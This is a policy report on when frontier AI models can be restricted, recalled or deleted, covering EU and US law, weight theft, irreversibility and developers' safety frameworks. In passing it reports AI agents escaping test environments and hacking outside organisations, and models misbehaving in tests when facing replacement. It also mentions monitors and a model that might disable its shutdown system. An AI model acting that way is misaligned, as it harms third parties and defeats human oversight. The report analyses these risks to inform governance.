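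Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose models become dangerous at 100 points, the best open model scores 80, and each new release raises the record by 3. The seventh release reaches 101. Every developer could truthfully say that its model added only 3 points, yet together they crossed the threshold. Wallace and colleagues warn about this pattern and advise developers to consider the absolute risk of a release as well as the marginal risk.

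A developer might defend a release by arguing that a rival will publish a similar model in a few months anyway. This is a reasonable defence of releasing a model that is clearly weaker than those already public, but not of being the first to publish a dangerous ability. A rival may well publish a similar model that soon, but a few months can be enough to repair many software flaws, and each developer that uses this argument makes it more likely to be true for the next.

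## When governments can order a model restricted, recalled or deleted

In most cases so far, the developer decided whether to intervene. Governments can sometimes force a developer to intervene, but their clearest powers apply to models already on the market. Their powers over training and internal use are weaker, and lawyers disagree about how far some of them extend.

### What withdrawal and recall mean in EU law

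Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines a withdrawal as a measure that aims to stop an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. It defines a recall as a measure that aims to get a system back from the people and organisations that use it professionally, take it out of service, or disable it.

Under Article 3, a developer that cuts off every business using its model through an API has recalled the model, because it has disabled something customers were already using. Engineers would usually call this a withdrawal, since those businesses have no copies to return.

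Both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do, not on whether it succeeds. If a developer asked everyone with a copy of its weights to delete it, the request would arguably be a recall in law even if thousands of copies survived.

Article 3 defines the two terms only for AI systems, but the Act also uses them for general-purpose models. The European Commission, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, will probably interpret the terms the same way for those models.

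### How the Commission can act against a model

The Commission can start by demanding documents and information from the developer under Article 91. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models), it can evaluate the model under Article 92. For this, it can request API access or the source code.

Article 93 lets the Commission request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers during these talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

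Although the Act uses the word "request", since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The Commission must first show the developer its preliminary findings and let it reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

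The Commission has so far taken only the first step with OpenAI and Anthropic. In October 2026, it sent both companies requests for information about the incidents in which their models hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson on 6 December as saying that the Commission was still assessing the replies. People who spoke to Bloomberg said formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission also wants to know whether the incidents affected any EU-based organisations.

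### Whether the AI Act covers research and testing

The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model is on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them.

The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that exception fits these incidents poorly. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data about a system's intended use, and neither company intended its models to leave the test environment.

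The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as its release and use. Stanciuc reports that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The companies could reply that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before release, so Article 55 does not apply to them.

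The Commission's power to act may therefore depend on which model was involved. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that OpenAI's July incident involved one of its GPT models and a model it had not yet released. The Commission has a stronger case over a model already on the market, because its developer has continuing duties. If the exclusion covers the unreleased model, the Commission could not use Article 93 to stop its training and would have to wait for its release.

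### California's rules on internal use and incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, explicitly covers internal use. It applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, though most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

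A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the same office. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. But the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore not have to report a model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone.

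The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law does not let anyone order a model shut down. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under two older, more general laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* focuses on what OpenAI did before release. It alleges that the company used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous and misled the public about its safeguards. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

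Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). "Abatement" means ending the alleged nuisance. The requests reported in the press concern how OpenAI develops and tests its models, not the deletion of a particular one. If Bonta wins, a judge could, for example, forbid certain tests until OpenAI has better isolation and monitoring.

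Such an order would probably matter more than the penalties, which Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) puts at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. The total could be far larger if the court counted every misleading message to the public as a separate violation, as California courts have sometimes done.

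OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. That reply does not address the allegation that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, though it may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant. The case is at an early stage, and suits like it can take years.

Four advocacy groups want a court to go further. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) seeks an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. As private parties, the groups can sue under this law only if the unfair practice cost them money or property, a requirement Bonta does not face.

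Most state suits against AI companies concern products people already use. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state wants limits on collecting data from children under 13. California's suit will be a better test of whether a court can control how a company trains and tests a model before release.

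### Federal powers in the United States

No US federal law gives an agency a general power to shut down a dangerous model. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would create that power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a company to slow or shut down a system that can cause catastrophic harm.

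A company without a working shutdown switch would face penalties of up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed a shutdown order up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call. Even the higher penalty might not deter a company that earned $100 million a day from a model, because it would lose more money by obeying than by paying. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers, so it is not yet clear whether an order could stop a training run.

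Congress has not passed the bill, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A separate Senate bill from John Kennedy would also require a switch but would let companies decide when to use it. Kennedy sought unanimous consent to pass it quickly in September, but Rand Paul objected, as The Express Tribune (2026) reported in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*. Paul argued that such a broad rule could affect search engines and medical software. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a broader AI regulation bill had also not passed by mid-November, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

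The federal government has nevertheless used an older law to force models offline. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an export control, which restricts who may receive goods or technology from the United States. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the country. Anthropic removed the models within hours of the order, whereas the Commission was still reading the companies' replies several weeks after its requests. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. But export controls are poorly targeted for safety, because they focus on foreign access and a fault in a model is just as dangerous when the user is American.

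Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord gives the government no new power to issue orders.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one of the framework's terms as "police yourselves". This is largely fair, although an outside auditor could find a fault that managers would prefer to ignore. If a company breaks a public promise, a state can also sue it over misleading statements, as California is now doing. The White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

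### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to delete models as well as data. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage company, set an important precedent. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled customers about face recognition and kept their photos after they closed their accounts.

Everalbum had 30 days to delete those photos. It had 90 days to delete numerical descriptions of the faces of users who had not consented, along with any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric data from the app's users. For each deletion, it had to send the FTC a written statement under penalty of perjury.

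In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete data that a weight-loss app had illegally collected from children, along with any algorithms built with that data. The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid went further by requiring the company to delete images from its face recognition system, delete the models derived from them, and tell other companies that held the images or models to delete them too.

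A company's sworn statement that it has deleted a model is only as reliable as its knowledge of its own files. The FTC can demand records and seek penalties for a false statement, but it would struggle to prove that no backup remains. A frontier developer would have to search for old checkpoints, fine-tuned variants and copies held by cloud partners. An order worded like Everalbum's might also leave unclear whether it covers a later model trained on the deleted model's outputs.

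Deletion would cost a frontier developer far more than it cost Everalbum. If unlawful data had gone into pretraining, the developer in the earlier examples would lose the $300 million spent on pretraining and the $60 million spent on post-training. Deleting only the data costs much less but leaves the model unchanged. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and destroy its pirated copies of books, but the settlement did not require it to delete any models.

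The FTC cases are a weaker precedent for a model that is dangerous but lawfully trained, because the FTC required deletion to keep companies from profiting from data they should not have had. The companies also agreed to these orders, so the settlements do not show what a court would impose on a developer that contested the case.

### What each power can reach

| Power | Training and internal use | API service | Published weights |
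|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Disputed | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Can stop the developer's own distribution |
| California's transparency law | Plans and reports, but no power to stop the work | The same | The same |
| California's suit | Its main target | Possible, if a judge orders it | Could at most restrict what OpenAI publishes |
| Proposed Kill Switch Act | Depends on rules not yet written | Shutdown order | Could stop only copies that a covered company runs |
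| US export controls | Could keep a model from foreign staff | Used in June 2026 | Published technology is generally exempt |
| White House accord | Voluntary controls and audits | The same | No means of recall |
| FTC deletion order | Possible if the company broke the law to build the model | The same | The company's own copies |

The Commission's clearest power begins only once a model is on the market, which is a particular problem for open weights. By then other people may hold copies, and they may have no duties under the Act. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

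The AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and non-EU developers of the most capable models must appoint a representative in the EU. But the Commission would find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no offices, assets or customers there. If such a company published dangerous weights, governments would have to rely on hosting and cloud companies within their own territory.

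## Where the points of no return lie

An order from a court or regulator comes too late if nobody can restore the earlier situation. A developer can pass a point of no return without publishing any weights, and sometimes without noticing.

### Four kinds of irreversibility

A step can become irreversible because copies of the weights leave the developer's control. The developer then depends on other people to delete them, and a recall fails if a single holder refuses.

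Knowledge can also spread too far to contain. Users learn things from a model, and rivals learn how to build a similar one. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) found that other groups commonly matched or improved on new results within one to two years, even when the original model was available only through an API. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, in November 2020, and other researchers published a comparable model, OpenFold, two years later.

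Copying can be much faster and cheaper than that. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 on an attempt to recreate ChatGPT by fine-tuning one of Meta's models on text generated by one of OpenAI's. They later took their model, Alpaca, offline because of concerns about cost and safety, but the instructions for making it stayed on GitHub.

Training methods are especially hard to keep secret. RAND, a US research organisation, points out that "algorithmic insights" are harder to protect than weights because they are not all in one place. A company can lock away the files that contain its weights, but an idea for more efficient training may be in source code, chat messages and the memories of employees who change jobs.

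A model's actions can have effects that remain after the model stops. This can happen before any release, as it did when Claude got into three outside organisations during testing.

Finally, reversal can remain technically possible but become too damaging commercially or politically. The protests over GPT-4o had this effect for a time. A serious enough emergency can still justify that damage, but weights that thousands of people have copied can't be recalled even in an emergency.

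### Which points are sharp and which are gradual

The table places each stage on the four scales.

| Stage | Copies | Knowledge | Actions | Cost of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Lost only through theft or a leak | Staff learn the training methods | Almost none | Lost computing time |
| Post-training | The same, with more versions to protect | The same | Possible once the model can use tools | Lost training and a later launch |
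| Internal deployment | The same, with more people and systems involved | Staff and other models learn from its outputs | Changes to the company's systems, and possibly to others' | Slower research |
| API release | Partners may also hold copies | Users learn from it and rivals can distil it | Whatever customers' tools allow | Broken products, lost revenue and protests |
| Open-weight release | Out of the developer's control for good | Anyone can study the weights | The developer cannot stop them | Full reversal is not for sale at any price |

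Losing control of copies of a model is an abrupt point of no return, which a developer can pass within an hour. The date is known when the model is published, but a developer may learn of a theft months later or never.

The point of no return for a single action is sharp. If a model deletes the only copy of a database, the data is lost in a second. The risk of such an action rises more gradually as the developer gives the model more tools, permissions and users, but it jumps when the model first gets access to the internet or to the developer's own systems.

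Most knowledge spreads gradually because people need time to understand and use it. But if a model gives out a short, complete set of instructions for something dangerous, one answer to one person may be enough to cause harm.

The cost of reversal rises so gradually that a developer can easily miss when it becomes too high. Suppose that withdrawing a model would cost $40 million at launch, that this cost grows by 10% a month as customers build products on the model, and that the developer would pay up to $100 million to remove a certain fault. After about ten months, withdrawal would cost more than the developer is willing to pay.

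### The Llama leak of 2023

Theft or a leak at any earlier stage can result in an unplanned open release. The best-known case involved LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta sent the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, under a licence for non-commercial research.

Within about a week, people had posted the weights on several websites. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that a member of the message board 4chan shared them as a torrent. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Meta asked websites to remove the model, and a copy on GitHub went offline after a copyright complaint. By then, 4chan members were claiming to run the model on their own machines.

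Two US senators later criticised Meta's vetting as apparently minimal (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2023). Meta defended its approach as a balance between responsibility and openness, and Fortune (2023) reported that the company would continue its open research. It has since deliberately published the weights of later Llama models.

Better vetting might not have prevented the leak, though the senators had a point. If a developer sends weights to 1,000 people and each has a one in 1,000 chance of passing them on, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. Staged release works through an API because the developer can cut off a user who breaks the rules. Sending weights to a large group is close to an open release, however carefully the developer chooses the members.

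The LLaMA leak is evidence of how quickly weights spread and how little takedown requests achieve. It is a poor guide to the harm a similar leak could do now, because LLaMA was far weaker than today's frontier models.

### What a thief could do with stolen weights

Anderljung and colleagues note that a thief can steal a model before its developer deploys it. Such a theft would be worse in one respect than a planned open release, because the developer may not have finished testing the model or training it to refuse harmful requests. The thief might get a "helpful-only" version.

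*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief can remove any safeguards on a stolen model and distribute the modified model widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a thief would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage companies to be careful.

A thief might also keep the weights secret. A government that stole a model to use in its own hacking operations would have little reason to share it, so fewer people would have copies than if the weights were published. But the developer would be less likely to discover the theft and warn anyone in danger.

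A developer can slow the theft of a model by limiting how fast data can leave its systems. A thief could take the 2-terabyte working copy of a trillion-parameter model in about four and a half hours over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to 1 megabyte per second, the same theft would take 23 days, which gives security staff much more time to notice it. The limit does not help against an employee who can carry a copy out on a hard drive.

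### How well developers protect their weights

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). A company at level 1 can keep out amateurs. Level 3 is meant to withstand criminal hacking groups and dishonest employees. Level 5 is meant to withstand the most capable governments when the company is one of their main targets.

No frontier developer appears to have reached level 5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice falls short of it. The speaker in the May 2025 talk *Security* estimated that most frontier developers were between levels 2 and 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. This was one expert's guess, and companies may have improved since.

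Anthropic's published policy was roughly consistent with that estimate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a security standard that covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and broad, untargeted hacking by governments. The standard did not cover governments that develop new methods to attack a particular target, although Anthropic expected to need that protection later.

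The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights as of December 2025. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a skilled thief might leave no trace, and a company that discovered a theft might not announce it.

Several incidents in 2026 exposed weaknesses in other parts of AI companies' security. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that Anthropic accidentally left the details in a data store that outsiders could read. International Business Times reports in *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) that in September, researchers from the security company Hacktron AI used Claude to help them reach OpenAI's private code during security testing.

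In an incident that came closer to the models themselves, a group reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's outside suppliers and used it continuously from its release (Fortune, 2026). A security executive told Fortune that a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access.

None of these reports describes a theft of weights, which companies presumably guard more closely than draft announcements. Unauthorised access is also much easier to reverse than theft, because the developer can close the account or disconnect the supplier. But the incidents involved ordinary weaknesses, such as a misconfigured data store and a poorly protected supplier, and a thief might exploit similar ones to reach weights.

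According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers could make some security improvements soon, but securing buildings and the supply of hardware would probably take years. Companies also lack the secret intelligence that governments have about likely attackers. A developer that starts this work only once it has a dangerous model will have to protect that model with whatever security it already has.

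### Deleting weights and preserving them

Deleting every copy of a model makes theft impossible, but it cannot be undone. Replacing the model in the earlier examples would cost $360 million and would produce a slightly different model, because training involves chance.

Deletion also destroys evidence. Investigators may need the weights to find out why a model misbehaved, and researchers may later develop better ways of examining it. If the same fault appears in a successor, the developer will want to compare the two models.

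In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It wants to be able to make old models available again for users who value them and for research.

Anthropic also gives a safety reason for not deleting retired models. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Anthropic hopes models will find retirement less threatening if it does not involve deletion. Its most speculative reason is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

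Storing a model's weights is cheap, since 2 terabytes fit on one ordinary hard drive, but keeping models in service is expensive because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number offered. Anthropic therefore still retires models. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and to API customers who ask for it, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

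In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz welcomes the promise but points out that it would end if Anthropic ceased to exist. He suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights in that case. This would close a gap, although the new holder would need equally good security.

Keeping the weights is a better default than deleting them for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, because the developer can still delete them later. To guard against theft, a developer can store an encrypted copy offline and divide the key among several people, so that no single employee can restore the model.

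Deletion makes more sense for a variant that is dangerous and easy to recreate. If a developer fine-tunes a model to be as harmful as possible for a test, it can delete that version afterwards and keep the original weights and a secure record of the method. Anthropic's promise allows this, since it does not cover experimental versions that the company neither releases nor uses significantly.

### Why control is easiest when developers know least

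David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and called it the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they understand the harm, the technology is part of everyday life, and changing it is slow and expensive.

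One of his examples is an early twentieth-century British Royal Commission on the motor car, which considered dust from untarred roads the car's most serious problem. Nobody could then have predicted the car's larger effects confidently enough to act on them, and by the time those effects were clear, people had already built their towns around it.

Frontier models fit the first half of the dilemma well. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei as saying that a developer has to give a model to a million people to discover some of its abilities. They also mention a user who found, years after GPT-3's release, that a meaningless string of letters made it malfunction.

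How quickly a developer loses control of a model depends on the stage. At the API stage, the developer has both knowledge and control for a while, and loses control only gradually as customers come to depend on the service, whereas a developer that publishes the weights loses control immediately.

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct, and actively looking for mistakes. He did not think better forecasts would solve the problem. His advice is an argument for AI developers to stay longer at the API stage, provided that they use the time to look for faults.

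### The value of keeping options open

Economists worked out how much such flexibility is worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how much people will value it in future. The owner can still develop the area later if it is preserved now, but cannot restore what was there after developing it and regretting the decision.

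Arrow and Fisher showed that comparing the average benefit of developing with the average benefit of preserving undervalues preservation, because an owner who waits can decide after learning more. Decision-makers should therefore reduce the expected benefit of an irreversible step to reflect the options it removes, even if they have no particular dislike of risk.

Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974). He considered a decision irreversible if it greatly reduces the range of later choices for a long time. He showed that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will take irreversible steps too often, and called this the irreversibility effect.

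Both results depend on learning, because waiting has no option value if the developer learns nothing in the meantime or would go ahead whatever it learned. In December 2026, Anthropic was delaying the training of its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The value of those weeks depends on what the company tests and repairs, and on whether it would wait longer if the tests went badly.

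### A worked example

Suppose that releasing a model is worth 100 if it is safe and costs 1,000 if it is dangerous, in arbitrary units, and that the chance of danger is 5%. Publishing the weights immediately has an expected value of

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45.

The developer could instead offer the model through an API first and publish the weights later if no danger appears. The delay cuts the benefit of a safe model to 90. If the model is dangerous and the developer detects this in time, it withdraws the model and limits the harm to 100. If it misses the danger, the harm is still 1,000. With an 80% chance of detection, the expected value is

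0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 1,000) = 71.5.

Starting with API access has a value of 35.5 + 45q, where q is the chance of detection. It is the better choice when this value exceeds 45, which requires q to be above about 21%, so even fairly poor monitoring justifies the delay.

A developer that ignored what it could learn would set q to zero, compare 35.5 with 45, and publish immediately. The difference between 35.5 and 71.5 is the option value in Arrow and Fisher's argument.

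The result is sensitive to the chance that the model is dangerous. With 80% detection, waiting is better only if that chance exceeds about 1.4%. At 1%, waiting adds an average loss of 9.9 and prevents an average loss of at most 9, so immediate publication is better even if detection is perfect. But if a dangerous model would cause a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, waiting is better at 1% as long as detection exceeds 10%. Developers can rarely tell a 1% chance of danger from a 5% one before release, so the choice depends largely on how bad they think the worst outcome could be.

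### What the example leaves out

The example leaves out rivals. If another company publishes an equally dangerous model during the delay, the harm happens anyway. With 80% detection, waiting stops being worthwhile once the chance of such a release exceeds about 74%. That is a high probability, although the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Theft of the weights during the API stage would have the same effect as a rival's release.

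The example also assumes that monitoring catches mild and severe dangers equally well, but a model skilled enough to do great harm may also be better at avoiding detection. Suppose that half of dangerous models would cause harm of 200 and monitoring always catches them, while the other half would cause harm of 1,800 and monitoring catches 60%. The average harm is still 1,000 and average detection is still 80%, but the value of API access first falls from 71.5 to 63.5. Detection and withdrawal can also fail together, for instance if the model has disabled the system meant to stop it.

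Waiting harms people who would benefit from the model, and a loss of 10 may understate that harm. If the delay removed more than about 38% of the benefit, immediate publication would be better even with 80% detection. A single total also doesn't show that the people who lose by waiting, perhaps patients or small companies that cannot afford the API, may not be the people the delay protects. Some of these losses are irreversible, since a patient who dies before a treatment arrives does not benefit from a later release. In such cases, Arrow and Fisher's argument no longer automatically favours delay, because both choices remove options.

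## How commitments should change as options narrow

A developer that waits until launch week to decide how much risk to accept has to decide while customers, investors and its own staff are waiting for the model. Most frontier developers have therefore published rules in advance. METR lists conditions for halting development among the elements these policies share. The rules are more detailed for public release than for training or staff use. Companies also disagree about what to do when a rival is less careful.

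### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. One of its conditions for tracking a capability is that the harm must be either immediate or irreversible.

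Each kind of ability has a High and a Critical threshold. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, while one at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger. For self-improvement, a model is High if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. It is Critical if, for example, it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

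OpenAI must secure a High model against theft while developing it and have safeguards in place before deploying it, because such a model mainly becomes dangerous when outsiders get access to it. A Critical model might cause a disaster from inside the laboratory, so it needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so its rule was to "halt further development" until it had.

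The company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the test results and decides whether a model has reached a threshold. If it has, staff write a second report on the ways severe harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group then makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

### OpenAI's reviews between stages

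In November 2026, OpenAI said that a model and its safeguards must also pass a safety review before the model moves from research to staff use, and another before it moves to outside users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

The reviews cover different questions because isolation protects less once a model leaves research. The review before staff use includes the behaviour tests described earlier and a check of whether monitors can catch the model's unsafe actions. 日本時事新聞 reports that before public release, the company looks again at the alerts from staff use and brings in outside testers for its most capable models.

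This design is sensible because each stage produces evidence for the next decision. But the last of the three stages covers all outside users, and there is no separate stage for publishing the weights. The older framework partly fills that gap by treating the release of weights as a change that can require a new assessment.

### What Anthropic promised and what replaced it

Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required protections, and committed the company to pausing training if its models became more capable than its protections allowed.

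The October 2024 version also covered models that Anthropic had already finished. If a model passed a threshold and neither the required safeguards nor temporary substitutes were adequate, Anthropic would withdraw it and offer customers a weaker model. If the company could not protect the weights, it would delete them. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need these measures.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced this structure. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any protection it already had. Some stricter protections, including RAND's fourth level of security, became "industry-wide recommendations". Anthropic reasoned that some promises make sense only if other companies match them, because a careful company that falls behind can do less for safety.

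Anthropic has replaced its old promises with reports on the risks of its models and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of dated goals. The wording is much softer, because the old policy set out what Anthropic would stop doing if it failed, while a roadmap goal only commits it to try. One goal, quoted in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), was to build an automated system for finding jailbreaks, and the company added, "We have moderate confidence that we can achieve this goal."

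Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps the same main parts. Its first appendix is titled "Commitments Related to Competitors", and the safety levels now appear only in notes at the end.

In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and argued that if Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on other companies, it could have written that from the start. This is a fair objection. GovAI's point that existing protections stayed in place does not answer it, because the promise to pause mattered for future models whose protections did not yet exist.

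Anthropic (2026) announced in April that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, could request outside reviews of the risk reports and would have to approve the reviewers.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also considers reversible and irreversible threats from internal use separately, and reaches a similar conclusion about both, that catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated". If irreversible steps need stronger evidence, "likely" should not be enough for both.

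### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without further protection. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. In the third version, from September 2025, Google DeepMind extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that are very good at AI research.

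Meta sets out much earlier, at the start of work on each frontier model, whether it expects internal use, a limited or controlled trial, a closed release or an open one. It also picks a group of comparable models and uses them during development to judge whether the new model is progressing faster than expected.

The type of release Meta plans affects which tests it runs. Meta normally tests a version of the model without safety measures, which is especially useful for an open release because users can remove those measures. Its Chief AI Officer has the final say on every type of deployment. Planning for openness from the start is a good idea, but more people should be able to refuse an open release than a trial that Meta can end the next day.

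OpenAI's rule for Critical models is the clearest of the four companies' commitments on training, since Anthropic gave up its own. For staff use, OpenAI requires a review of every frontier model. Google DeepMind's rule covers only certain abilities, and Meta sends summaries of its internal risk assessments to authorities where appropriate. All four companies have rules for public release. Meta has the most developed plan for open weights, though it still makes the decision itself.

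### Why the burden of proof should rise

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is unclear. Early in training, it is reasonable to continue unless someone finds a problem, but people who want to publish a model's weights should first have to show that doing so is safe.

A simple calculation explains why the standard should change even if the model stays the same. Let B be the benefit of taking a step with a safe model, H the harm that a dangerous model would do if nobody stopped it, and r the share of that harm the developer could still prevent or reverse. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, the step is worthwhile on average when

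(1 − p)B > p(1 − r)H, or p < B / (B + (1 − r)H).

Suppose, for illustration, that B is 10 and H is 1,000. If the developer could prevent 99% of the harm during an isolated training run, it could accept up to a 50% chance that the model is dangerous. The limit would be about 9% for staff use if the developer could prevent 90% of the harm, and about 2% for an API if it could prevent 50%. For published weights, where it could prevent almost none of the harm, the limit would be about 1%.

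A step that helps more people may also have a larger benefit. If publishing the weights were worth 50 instead of 10, the limit would be about 5%. This larger benefit can justify more risk, but in this example publication would still have to meet a stricter standard than staff use. The option value of waiting, calculated in the previous section, further weakens the case for immediate publication.

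Developers do not know p to within a few percentage points, so they could not apply the formula mechanically. It is most useful for exposing an inconsistency. A company that demands the same evidence for a staff trial and an open release is either too strict about the trial or too lax about the release.

### What to settle before each step

The developer should set the standard before it sees the results. If managers learn that a model scored 82 before deciding whether the limit should be 80 or 85, the people who want a release will find reasons to choose 85.

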